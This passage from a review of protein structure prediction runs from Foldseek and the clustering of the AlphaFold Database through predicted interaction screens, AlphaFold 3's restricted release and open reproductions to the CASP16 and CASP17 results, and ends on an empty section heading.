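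Van Kempen and colleagues tested Foldseek by searching the first release of the AlphaFold Database for structures similar to a coronavirus enzyme that copies RNA. The search took 6 seconds, compared with 33 hours for TM-align and 10 days for Dali, an older program. Foldseek's ten best matches were all known relatives of the enzyme.

Foldseek trades some sensitivity for speed, so it misses some relatives that a slower search would find. The team tested the programs on 11,211 structures that experts had already classified, measuring the share of a protein's true relatives that each program ranked above its first false match. Foldseek reached 86% of Dali's sensitivity and 88% of TM-align's, and did better than a third program, CE.

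Foldseek also works well on predictions whose domains are at the wrong angle to each other, while a program that superimposes whole chains may miss a relative. Van Kempen and colleagues inspected 1,675 high-scoring matches that looked false, including some in which Foldseek had correctly matched the separate parts of two proteins even though those parts were arranged differently. EMBL-EBI added Foldseek to the AlphaFold Database's website in September 2024.

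### Sorting 214 million structures

Once searches were fast enough, researchers could count the different structures in the database. In *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023) first grouped proteins that shared at least half their sequence. They then compared the most confident predictions from each group with one another, using a clustering version of Foldseek. This comparison took just over five days on 64 cores.

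| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Predictions in the database | 214,684,311 |
| Groups with similar sequences | 52,327,413 |
| Groups with similar structures | 18,661,407 |
| Groups with at least two members, without fragments | 2,302,908 |

Another 13 million structures matched no other structure. Their average pLDDT was 59, compared with 72 for the 2.3 million clusters, so many of them are probably disordered or badly predicted proteins rather than new kinds of structure.

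About half of the clusters at least partly resembled a structure in the PDB. For 711,705 clusters, or 31%, the researchers found neither a similar PDB structure nor an annotation in the databases of known protein families. These clusters are mostly small and contain only 4% of the proteins in the database, so biologists already knew something about the families of most proteins.

The team examined more closely 33,842 unannotated clusters with an average pLDDT above 90. A program found 1,770 possible binding pockets in the clusters' best structures, but 579 of these covered more than 40% of the protein. When the researchers inspected such structures, they found them loose and lacking ordinary helices and sheets, and suspected that several were wrong despite their high scores. Searching a large database for unfamiliar structures will also turn up its errors, because a wrong prediction is likely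 to look unfamiliar.

The clusters also show that most protein structures are old. 23% of clusters have members across all cellular life, and only about 4% come from a single species. Thirteen contained only human proteins. Nine of those had low-confidence structures, and the other four included a herpesvirus protein and an unlabelled fragment, so the team found no good evidence of a structure that had evolved in humans alone. It did find bacterial proteins that resemble the human immune proteins BPI and AIM2. These may share an ancestor with the human proteins, although similar shapes can also evolve separately.

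Whole proteins are an awkward unit for this kind of survey because evolution reuses domains in different combinations. Lau, Bordin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains*, used three programs to cut every prediction into domains and kept the domains the programs agreed on. They found nearly 365 million, over 100 million more than sequence methods could detect. After removing duplicate proteins, they linked nearly 80% of the remaining domains to known groups in CATH, a catalogue of domain structures.

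The remaining 73 million domains could be new folds, very distant relatives of known ones or bad models. After filtering out doubtful cases, Lau and colleagues were left with 7,427 clusters that looked well folded but resembled no known domain. They also set aside 6,433 clusters of highly symmetrical structures, including a propeller with 11 blades. No exact line separates a new fold from a very distorted old one, so these clusters are candidates for new folds.

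A few thousand candidates is a small number to find among 365 million domains, perhaps because structural biologists had already found most of the common folds. But AlphaFold learned from their structures, so it may also be worse at predicting folds missing from the PDB. Researchers cannot tell from predictions alone which explanation matters more.

The survey added more to what biologists knew about combinations of domains. CATH contained 5,111 pairs of domain families in contact. Lau and colleagues found another 10,701 in the predictions, counting only contacts with a favourable PAE. The AlphaFold Database now displays the domain annotations, which cover more than 165 million of its proteins, according to Bertoni and colleagues.

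### Predicting complexes and scoring them

Separate proteins touch each other in much the same way as domains within one protein, so AlphaFold 2 could be adapted to predict complexes. In late 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained on complexes from the PDB. Researchers can join the sequence alignments of two proteins before giving them to such a program, putting the two proteins from the same species in one row. Residues that vary together can then reveal contacts between the proteins as well as within them.

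AlphaFold-Multimer produces a model for any two sequences, including those of proteins that never meet. Users therefore need a score that shows whether to believe the contact, and most have used ipTM. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, explains how the program calculates it. For chains A and B,

$$\text{ipTM}(A\to B)=\max_{i\in A}\;\frac{1}{L_B}\sum_{j\in B}\;\sum_{b=1}^{64}\frac{q_{ijb}}{1+(e_b/d_0)^2}$$

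where L_B is the length of chain B, and q and e are the bin probabilities and midpoints from the PAE formula. The program aligns the model on one residue of A and estimates how well it has placed every residue of B. A residue of B scores close to 1 if its expected error is small, and 0.5 if the error equals d₀, a scale that grows with the combined length L of the chains:

$$d_0=1.24\,\sqrt[3]{L-15}-1.8$$

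The program averages the scores over B for each residue of A and keeps the highest average. It then repeats the calculation with A and B swapped and reports the higher of the two values.

The trouble comes from averaging over the whole chain. Many proteins have long disordered stretches that take no part in binding, and these score badly however good the rest of the model is. Dunbrack demonstrated this with KRAS and part of RAF1, two human signalling proteins that bind each other. With only the folded parts, ipTM was 0.9. Adding disordered sequence to RAF1 alone left it at 0.9, because the program could still average over the fully ordered KRAS chain. After he added 120 disordered residues to both chains, 59% of KRAS was ordered, with residues scoring about 0.9, and 41% was disordered, with residues scoring about 0.2. The average is

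$$0.59\times0.9+0.41\times0.2\approx0.61$$

and the program reported 0.59. The predicted contact had not changed.

Users had been getting around this by trimming their sequences and running the prediction again, but that requires knowing which parts bind. Dunbrack's alternative, ipSAE, needs only the PAE table that AlphaFold already provides:

$$\text{ipSAE}(A\to B)=\max_{i\in A}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\substack{j\in B\\ \text{PAE}_{ij}<c}}\;\frac{1}{1+(\text{PAE}_{ij}/d_0)^2}$$

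ipSAE averages only over residues with a PAE below a cutoff, which Dunbrack suggests setting at 10 or 15 Å. It also calculates d₀ from the number of those residues instead of the full length of the chains. For KRAS and RAF1 with disorder in both chains, ipSAE was 0.8.

The change to d₀ prevents a few low errors that occur by chance from producing a high score. For example, applying the cutoff alone gave a score of 0.46 to RAF1 and RIPK1, two human proteins that are not known to bind each other. Only 75 residues had passed the cutoff, so recalculating d₀ reduced it from 11.75 to 3.05 Å. With the lower d₀, a residue with an error of 10 Å scores 0.09 instead of 0.58. The pair's overall score fell to 0.04.

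Dunbrack tested ipTM and ipSAE on 40 pairs of proteins with recent experimental structures and 70 false pairs made by mixing them. With full-length sequences, the ipTM scores of true and false pairs overlapped between about 0.3 and 0.7, while ipSAE separated them better. The test was small, and more than a third of its pairs were real, a far higher share than in a search of the whole proteome.

### One true pair in a thousand

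Humans have about 20,000 proteins, which can form about 200 million pairs. Estimates of the number that really bind run from 74,000 to 200,000, or at most about one pair in 1,000. The share of a screen's hits that are real, its precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where π is the share of all tested pairs that are real, r is the share of real pairs that the test finds (its recall) and f is the share of other pairs that it wrongly accepts.

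Suppose a test finds 80% of the protein pairs that interact and wrongly accepts 1% of those that don't. If 1,000 of a million pairs interact, the test finds 800 of them but also accepts 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 800 of the 10,790 hits, or about 7%, are real. That share would be much higher for a list in which a larger fraction of the pairs interact.

| Real pairs among those tested | Share of hits that are real |
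|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% |

If 1 in 1,000 pairs truly interact, reaching 90% precision without losing recall would require the test to accept only about one in 11,000 non-interacting pairs. Many researchers have instead narrowed the search to proteins that are likely to meet. Schmid and Walter (2025) tested nearly every pairing of about 300 human proteins that maintain the genome, which took some 40,000 predictions. They also trained a classifier, SPOC, to pick out the AlphaFold-Multimer models most likely to reflect a functional interaction.

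### A screen of the human proteome

Zhang, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting protein-protein interactions in the human proteome*, tried to search the whole proteome for interacting proteins. They needed better evidence of how human proteins and their partners vary together across species, but a standard sequence database covered only 3,082 of the species they wanted. Biologists had sequenced the genomes of many more animals without identifying the proteins they encode. The team extracted protein sequences from about 30 petabytes of this raw data and built alignments from 21,414 species.

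AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 model known complexes better than AlphaFold 2, but they were poor at finding interacting protein pairs when such pairs were rare. They did better than the other methods when one pair in ten interacted, but worse when one in 1,000 did. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because DeepMind trained them on proteins that bind. A network trained without non-binding pairs may learn to put any two proteins together.

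The team therefore trained a faster network, RF2-PPI, on both binding and non-binding pairs. The PDB had too few complexes for this, so the researchers used pairs of touching domains from AlphaFold Database predictions as examples of binding. This gave them 223,441 groups of examples, 17 times as many as the PDB complexes provided.

The researchers left out pairs of proteins that occupy different parts of the cell, which reduced 191 million pairs to about 111 million. A quick statistical test cut these to 43.6 million, and RF2-PPI cut them to 1.9 million, which AlphaFold 2 then modelled. The researchers also ran separate searches on pairs for which earlier studies offered some evidence of interaction. Because a larger share of these pairs should actually interact, the researchers could accept lower scores and still expect 90% precision.

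| Pairs searched | Number | Accepted at an estimated 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence required | 111 million | 4,379 |
| Evidence of a genetic association | 5.2 million | 7,201 |
| Earlier evidence of physical interaction | 1.15 million | 14,129 |

The lists overlap, and together they contain 17,849 pairs, an estimated 8% to 22% of all human interactions. Of these, 3,631 were missing from the main interaction databases. One new pair is GPR143 and HPS1, which both help make the cell's pigment-containing compartments. Four mutations in GPR143 that cause albinism of the eye are located where the two proteins appear to touch.

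The precision figure is hard to verify by computation. To compare methods, the team used 3,000 well-supported pairs and 30,000 random ones, and gave the real pairs less weight to imitate a ratio of one real pair in 1,000. At a recall of 20%, a method with 90% precision would wrongly accept fewer than one of the 30,000 random pairs. A single chance error would noticeably change the measured precision, so laboratory tests of the predictions are especially valuable.

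### Laboratory tests of the screens

*Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* (2026) reports such tests. The researchers used yeast two-hybrid assays, in which two proteins switch on a gene in a yeast cell if they bind. These assays miss most real interactions. The version used for yeast proteins detected 22% of a reference set of known pairs, so a negative result for one pair is weak evidence that the two proteins don't bind. The researchers therefore compared the share of pairs that tested positive in different groups.

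They tested a random sample of 3,222 of the human predictions. Raising some of the score cutoffs left 89% of the full list. Predictions above the new cutoffs tested positive about as often as well-documented interactions from the literature, which supports the claim of high precision but does not confirm a figure of exactly 90%. Previously unreported pairs were overrepresented among those below the cutoffs.

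Of the 15,799 human protein pairs that scored above the cutoffs for reliable predictions, 82% had already appeared in experimental data, either as the same pair, as a similar pair in another species or as members of one larger complex. The other 2,869 were new. This number depends heavily on what researchers count as known. *Computing the Human Interactome*, the preprint of the human screen, had listed 5,578 new interactions.

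The difference was greater in yeast. Lab Manager's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Predicts Protein Interactions* reported that an earlier screen led by Qian Cong and David Baker had identified more than 100 probable complexes for the first time. In the 2026 assessment, 969 of that screen's pairs met the stricter cutoff, and only 30 were entirely new. A fresh yeast two-hybrid screen by the assessors found 1,880 pairs of different proteins, 1,382 of them new.

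The assessors had produced the experimental map themselves and designed its assay to find interactions that other assays miss, so the comparison favours their approach to discovery. It also undervalues some predictions. Another 140 of the yeast pairs were already known to belong to the same complex, but the predictions showed that the paired proteins touch and where they do so.

The computational screens mostly missed interactions with small contact surfaces. In many of these, a short piece of a disordered region binds to a folded domain. The human screen recovered such interactions less than half as often as those between two folded domains, partly because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately excluded many poorly conserved disordered regions that produced false hits.

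Prediction was more useful after an experiment had found that two proteins interact. AlphaFold 2 gave confident models for 237 of 1,637 pairs from the new yeast map that previously had no structural model. The assay had shown that these proteins bind but not how, and the models suggested which residues to mutate next.

### Complexes in the AlphaFold Database

On 16 March 2026 EMBL-EBI announced that it was adding predicted complexes to the AlphaFold Database. EMBL-EBI, NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Seoul National University predicted 31 million complexes from 4,777 proteomes, as Han, Tsenkov and colleagues describe in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*. About 23.4 million were homodimers, made of two copies of the same protein, and the other 7.6 million were heterodimers, made of two different proteins.

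The partners released 1,754,242 homodimers, about 7% of those they had predicted. To qualify, a model needed an ipSAE of at least 0.6 in both directions, an average pLDDT of at least 70 and few clashes between the backbones. The website labels 342,738 of the released complexes as low confidence because their ipSAE is below 0.7.

Han and colleagues tested the ipSAE cutoff on 1,968 homodimers and 2,211 single-chain proteins from the PDB. Of the homodimers, 66% passed, and 86% of all the structures that passed were real homodimers. Those figures imply that about 10% of the single-chain proteins also passed. The error rate for the whole database must be different, since only 7% of all the homodimer predictions passed the full set of filters. The 86% may not apply to the database either, because nearly half of the proteins in the test were homodimers.

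The partners held back the heterodimers. Only 56,956, less than 1%, met the same criteria, although every pair came from a database of reported physical associations. Pairs of proteins with similar lengths and sequences passed more often, which suggested that the cutoffs favoured complexes resembling homodimers. The team had also combined the two proteins' alignments without matching them by species, which gave the network less information about how different proteins vary together. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* says another 18 million lower-confidence homodimers would be available for bulk download.

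### How sperm recognize eggs

A narrower screen was useful in the search for proteins that join sperm to egg. Biologists had identified many proteins that mammals need for this step. But according to *Beginning of life molecular lock and key of fertilisation found*, from the Research Institute of Molecular Pathology in Vienna, they had confirmed direct binding between only two, Izumo1 on the sperm and Juno on the egg.

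Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2024), in *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, used AlphaFold-Multimer to look for partners of four proteins known to matter in fertilization, including Izumo1 and another sperm protein, Spaca6. They paired each with about 1,400 proteins that the testis makes and that cells either secrete or carry in their membranes, for a total of about 5,600 pairs. If the program wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, this search would have produced about 56 false hits, compared with about 2 million in a search of all human pairs.

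The screen predicted that Izumo1 and Spaca6 form a complex with Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to fertilization. The researchers then found that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile. This showed that the protein was necessary but not that it bound the other two, so they also tested for binding. The three proteins interacted in zebrafish sperm, and the human versions interacted in a test tube.

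AlphaFold also predicted that the three zebrafish sperm proteins together bind Bouncer, a protein on the fish egg. Deneke and colleagues concluded that the binding site forms only when the sperm proteins come together. Mammalian sperm appear to use the same complex to bind Juno, which is not a version of Bouncer.

In *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse*, another team instead identified Tmem81 by noticing that its predicted structure resembled those of Izumo1 and Spaca6. The team then predicted interactions among known fertilization proteins and obtained a complex of these three proteins with Juno and a second egg protein, CD9. The journal's editors judged the experimental validation incomplete. Both teams relied on AlphaFold, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the tests in fish and mice.

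Those tests were probably the slowest part of the discovery. Breeding animals that lack both copies of a gene usually takes at least two generations, or several months in zebrafish or mice, while a laboratory with enough processors can run thousands of predictions at once.

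## 2024 to 2026: AlphaFold 3, restricted access and the models that followed

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold-Multimer model only proteins. In a cell, proteins also bind DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules, and many carry sugars or phosphate groups. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, published AlphaFold 3, which predicts proteins together with these other components as a single structure. Researchers call this co-folding. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's code on the day its paper appeared, but it published AlphaFold 3 without code, and many structural biologists protested.

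### From proteins to mixtures

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that handles nearly every type of molecule in the PDB. The user enters the sequences of any proteins, DNA and RNA, and describes each small molecule in SMILES, a text notation for atoms and bonds (ethanol is CCO). The network treats each amino acid, each nucleotide and each atom of a small molecule as a separate unit.

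AlphaFold 3 relies less on the sequence alignment than AlphaFold 2 did. It processes the alignment in four simpler blocks, where AlphaFold 2 used 48, and then discards it. Another 48 blocks, called the Pairformer, continue processing the pair table. The alignment still affects accuracy, and predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, much as they were with AlphaFold-Multimer.

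Docking into AlphaFold 2's models had often failed because the predicted pocket did not fit the ligand. Co-folding predicts the pocket and the ligand together. Abramson and colleagues tested this approach on PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 protein–ligand structures released in 2021 or later, using a version of AlphaFold 3 trained only on structures from before October 2019. They counted a prediction as correct if the error in the ligand's position was below 2 Å after the predicted and experimental pockets were aligned.

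AlphaFold 3 did much better than Vina, a standard docking program, even though Vina started from the experimental structure of the protein with its ligand. AlphaFold 3 used only the protein's sequence and the ligand's SMILES text, which is all a chemist has for a protein whose structure nobody has solved.

AlphaFold 3 also outperformed specialized programs on complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, and AlphaFold-Multimer on complexes of proteins. On RNA alone, it did not match the best 2022 CASP entry, which human experts had helped prepare.

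### Building a structure from noise

AlphaFold 3 replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion module that works directly on atom coordinates. The older module used rigid backbone triangles and side-chain angles, which suit amino acids but would need many special rules for arbitrary small molecules.

During training, the program adds random noise to the atoms' true positions and the network tries to recover them. In the standard form of the method, training reduces

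$$\left\lVert D(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\,\sigma)-x\right\rVert^2$$

where x is the set of true coordinates, ε is random noise, σ is the amount of noise in ångströms and D is the network's estimate of the true coordinates. With a little noise, the network learns details such as bond lengths. With a lot, it has to learn how the whole complex fits together.

To make a prediction, the module starts from random positions and removes the noise in steps. At each step the network estimates where the atoms belong, and the program moves them part of the way there. In the simplest version, the new position is

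$$x_{\text{new}}=D+\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma}\,(x-D)$$

If the noise level falls from 10 to 8 Å, an atom 5 Å from its estimated position moves to 4 Å from it. The network then makes a new estimate, and the cycle repeats until little noise is left.

Each run produces one of the many structures the network could generate. Suppose a side chain is equally likely to be in either of two positions 4 Å apart. A network trained to minimize squared error would put it halfway between them, where it never is, while a diffusion network picks one of the two. The local geometry therefore looks realistic even when the prediction is uncertain, so the developers could drop the penalties for bad geometry that they had needed when training AlphaFold 2.

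Diffusion also makes some errors harder to see. AlphaFold 2 draws most disordered regions as loose ribbons, which users had learned to recognize. A diffusion network can fill the same region with compact, plausible structure that the protein doesn't have, an error that Abramson and colleagues call hallucination. They greatly reduced it by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 would learn to draw ribbons too. They also changed the ranking of candidate structures to favour those with more exposed surface.

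Some invented structure remains, but it usually has very low confidence scores, so users can catch most of it by checking pLDDT. They may miss it if they judge the model by its appearance.

AlphaFold 3's confidence scores needed a new training method. AlphaFold 2's method relied on finished predictions, but diffusion training works on one step at a time and never produces a complete structure. The developers therefore had the network generate complete structures quickly during training, using larger steps, and trained it to predict their errors.

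AlphaFold 3 also makes chemical mistakes. In 4.4% of the PoseBusters predictions, part of a molecule was the mirror image of the correct form, even though the developers had penalized such errors when ranking candidate structures. In one case, the program was given one form of a sugar acid and predicted another. Atoms sometimes overlap, and in complexes made of identical chains, whole chains have overlapped.

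### Publication without code

The AlphaFold 3 paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode but no runnable code. Researchers outside Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs could use the program only through AlphaFold Server, a website that allowed ten predictions a day for non-commercial work. The server offered a fixed list of ligands, so they could not test the program on new drug-like molecules.

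Within days, ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, had written an open letter to *Nature*'s editors titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Another of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, who later devised the ipSAE score, had repeatedly asked for the code while reviewing the AlphaFold 3 paper and did not get it. The scientists argued that the server was too limited for anyone to verify the paper's claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but said that this amount of disclosure suited an announcement on a company website, not a scientific paper.

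The daily limit made large screens impractical. The search for sperm and egg proteins that found Tmem81 needed about 5,600 predictions, which would have taken about 560 days at ten a day. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20, but the search would still have taken more than nine months. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, raised another problem in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. After AlphaFold 2's release, outside researchers had studied when and why it failed, and he said they could not do the same for AlphaFold 3 without its weights, the numbers a network learns in training.

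DeepMind said that a web server struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting its commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, an extract from a *Nature* news story. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, both for itself and with pharmaceutical companies. The server also let many biologists use AlphaFold 3 without any computing skills.

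*Nature* gave different reasons. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal allows exceptions to its code-sharing policy and considers factors such as the biosecurity risk that someone might use a program to make a biological weapon. A *Nature* editorial added that private companies fund most research worldwide but publish little of it in journals, so journals should work with them to get more of it peer reviewed.

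Biosecurity is a weak explanation for this decision. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, told reporters that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* pointed out that DeepMind had never given biosecurity as its reason.

The editorial's argument is stronger, because a journal that insists on code may get no paper at all. The critics answered that peer review is worth less if reviewers cannot run the program. They also objected that academics have to provide their code, and Wankowicz told GEN that *Nature* had created "a two-tiered set of standards, one for academics, one for for-profits".

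### The November 2024 release

After the letter had more than 500 signatures, AlphaFold 3's developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. By the end of May, more than 1,000 scientists had signed.

The developers kept the promise and released the code and weights on 11 November, according to an update to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* (2024) noted that the release came a few weeks after Hassabis and Jumper had received a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on protein structure prediction. On 27 November, *Nature* recorded the code's release in Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024).

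Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but researchers have to request the weights through a form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which sets out the terms. Only people working for non-commercial organizations, such as universities, may use the weights, and Google can refuse a request. Each copy carries an identifier that ties it to the person who requested it. Users may publish their predictions but may not use them to train a similar program.

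By June 2026 Google DeepMind had loosened the terms for AlphaFold 3's code but not for its weights. According to its code page, the code is now under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A company can therefore adapt the program but would have to train its own weights, and the published code can only make predictions, not train a model.

### Open reproductions

Other groups had begun to build their own versions from the published description. The main ones were Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery; Protenix, from the technology company ByteDance; and Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). AlQuraishi's group started work on OpenFold3, partly so that others could train new versions, including on private data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported on a preview version in October 2025, 17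 months after AlphaFold 3's publication. The letter's warning that a reproduction would take months had, if anything, understated the delay in this case.

In June 2025 the MIT group and its partners released Boltz-2. *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with the others on PDB structures from 2024 and 2025 that differed significantly from anything in the models' training data. Boltz-2 did slightly better than Chai-1 and Protenix and slightly worse than AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3's lead was clearer for antibodies bound to their targets, especially targets unlike those in the training data.

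Boltz-2's developers trained it on experimental structures and on predictions from AlphaFold 2 for single proteins and Boltz-1 for complexes. AlphaFold 3's terms would have barred them from using its predictions, which were probably better. Boltz-2 improved most over Boltz-1 on RNA and protein-DNA complexes, the areas where the developers had added the most predicted structures.

An optional version, Boltz-2x, also reduces the chemical errors common to co-folding programs. It applies simple physical rules while it builds a structure, pushing overlapping atoms apart and correcting mirror-image errors. The resulting structures are more plausible and no less accurate, but a ligand with perfect geometry can still be in the wrong place.

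### Predicting how tightly a drug binds

A chemist choosing between two molecules needs to know which binds more tightly, and a structure alone doesn't show that. The most accurate computer method, free-energy perturbation, simulates the atoms while gradually changing one molecule into the other, and calculates the difference in binding energy. It is too slow and expensive to use on large numbers of molecules. Docking is fast but too inaccurate to rank them reliably.

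Boltz-2 predicts how strongly a ligand binds to a protein from its own predicted structure of the two together. Its developers trained this part of the model on millions of laboratory measurements from public databases. Laboratories use different conditions, which makes their figures hard to compare directly, so the training gives more weight to differences between molecules measured in the same experiment. If one laboratory's readings are all twice as high as another's, the ratio between its readings for two molecules is still correct.

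The program gives a probability that the molecule binds and an estimate of its IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, a paper that tests Boltz-2 on two drug targets, converts the second figure to a binding energy in kilocalories per mole:

$$E=1.364\times\bigl(6-\log_{10}\text{IC}_{50}\bigr)$$

with the IC50 in micromolar units. A molecule with an IC50 of 0.1 micromolar has a binding energy of about 9.5 kcal/mol. One that needs ten times the concentration has 8.2 kcal/mol. An error of 1.4 kcal/mol therefore makes a drug look ten times stronger or weaker than it is.

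Passaro and colleagues report that Boltz-2 approaches the accuracy of free-energy perturbation on standard tests and runs at least 1,000 times faster. It also outperformed every entry in the binding-strength category of the 2024 CASP round, but the developers ran this comparison after the round ended, so it was not a blind test. They then used Boltz-2 to guide a program that designs new molecules for TYK2, a human enzyme. More detailed simulations predicted that the molecules would bind tightly, but this still has to be tested by making them and measuring their binding.

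Even with an accurate figure for binding, chemists need to know more about a potential drug. When AlphaFold 3 appeared, Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted by GEN, wrote that better structures do not show whether a drug will be toxic or will survive the stomach and liver.

### A closed successor

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a more powerful system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). In a 27-page technical report, the company previewed some of the system's abilities, including predictions for proteins and ligands unlike those in its training data. Scientific American reported that the company was keeping the system proprietary and that the report left developers of open programs guessing how to match IsoDDE's results.

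Three months later Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion to develop the engine further and advance its own drug candidates (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Outside researchers could try AlphaFold 3 on a server and work from its pseudocode, but for IsoDDE they have only the company's account of what it can do.

| System | Who can use it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold Server | Anyone | Non-commercial work, with a limited choice of ligands |
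| AlphaFold 3 with its weights | Non-commercial organizations, on request | Non-commercial research, but not training similar programs |
| Chai-1, Protenix | Anyone, including companies | Academic and commercial work |
| Boltz-2 | Anyone, including companies | Academic and commercial work, including retraining |
| IsoDDE | Isomorphic Labs | Designing drugs |

A university biologist can now use any of these except IsoDDE. A small drug company cannot use AlphaFold 3's weights, but it can use Boltz-2, which is nearly as accurate on most kinds of structure.

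### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

The accuracy of co-folding depends heavily on how closely the protein and ligand resemble structures in the training data. Many new PDB entries show well-studied proteins with familiar kinds of ligand, and the PoseBusters test did not exclude cases similar to the training data. A model can therefore score well overall but do poorly on proteins unlike those it was trained on.

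Suppose 80% of a benchmark's cases resemble the training data and a program gets 85% of those right, but it gets only 35% of the others right. Its overall score is

$$0.8\times85\%+0.2\times35\%=75\%$$

A chemist working on a new kind of protein should expect 35%, not 75%.

The lower figure is hard to measure because so few suitable structures exist. Abramson and colleagues looked for ligands chemically bonded to proteins unlike those in the training data and found only five distinct groups. They found seven for attached sugars. In the 2024 CASP round, programs placed ligands least accurately when few similar structures were available.

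Predictions can be very good when there are many similar structures to learn from. In a 2025 competition, entrants predicted how molecules bind to the main protease (a protein-cutting enzyme) of two coronaviruses. They had 770 additional structures of similar ligands bound to these enzymes to learn from. The top six entries were all versions of Boltz-1 or AlphaFold 3 with extra training on such data. Boltz-2 later did better without extra training. Drug companies often have many structures of the protein they are working on, so the competition may be closer to their situation than a test on unfamiliar proteins.

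Researchers can also check whether changing or removing the ligand changes the prediction. Cereblon, a human protein that several cancer drugs bind, is open when empty and has been seen closed only with a ligand bound. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form with or without a ligand. Relying on familiar arrangements helped AlphaFold 2 predict zinc-binding sites, but it leads AlphaFold 3 to predict the wrong shape for empty cereblon.

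Abramson and colleagues report that running AlphaFold 3 repeatedly with different random numbers does not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution.

AlphaFold 3 predicts where antibodies touch their targets better than AlphaFold-Multimer did. This is the developers' best evidence that the model has learned more than familiar patterns. An antibody and its target do not evolve together over millions of years, so the sequence alignment contains little information about where they touch. Abramson and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that such networks can learn some of the chemistry and physics of binding.

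Those results took a great deal of computing. The developers ran each antibody complex from 1,000 random starting points instead of the usual five, and the top-ranked model was still improving at 1,000. If each start has a probability p of producing a correct model, the chance of getting at least one from n starts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each start has a 0.5% chance of producing a correct model, five starts give a 2.5% chance of at least one, and 1,000 give more than 99%. The extra starts help only if the confidence score ranks the correct model above the rest. The developers saw no such large gain for most other kinds of complex.

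### Accuracy at CASP16 and CASP17

CASP16, the 2024 round, gives the broadest blind comparison. More than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets. AlphaFold 3 came out during the round, and many groups used it. On its page for the next round, CASP (2026) describes the results as a possible plateau.

| What groups predicted | Accuracy in 2024 | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
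| Single proteins | Often close to experiment | Irregular stretches, shortened sequences, shapes that depend on a partner |
| Protein complexes | High in many cases | Antibodies and other immune proteins, large assemblies, few related sequences |
| RNA and DNA | Usually no better than older methods | Very poor without a similar known structure |
| Proteins with ligands | Often below experiment | Worst where few similar structures exist |

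For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the correct fold for every target. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, found almost no room for improvement in backbone predictions.

The organizers call immune complexes a major failure area for current methods, despite AlphaFold 3's progress with antibodies. They also reject claims that deep learning has solved RNA structure prediction. But they describe the confidence estimates that groups supply with their own models as consistently reliable. In 2024 they had not yet asked groups for these estimates on RNA or ligands, where users most need to be warned of errors.

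For CASP17, in 2026, the organizers concentrated on these weaknesses and gave immune complexes their own category. They also made predicting complexes harder by first releasing the sequences without the number of copies of each chain. Groups had to work this out themselves, as they would for a new protein, before the organizers gave the numbers and asked for a second set of models.

The round's conference opened in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes, immune complexes and predicting the number of copies of each chain. The team also came first among the automatic servers for complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA.

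The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional related sequences, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their models. Its success suggests that groups can still gain accuracy by generating more varied candidates and choosing better among them. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it does not show how much closer the winning models were to the experimental structures than those of 2024.

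## 2021 to 2026: What happened to the amount and choice of experimental work

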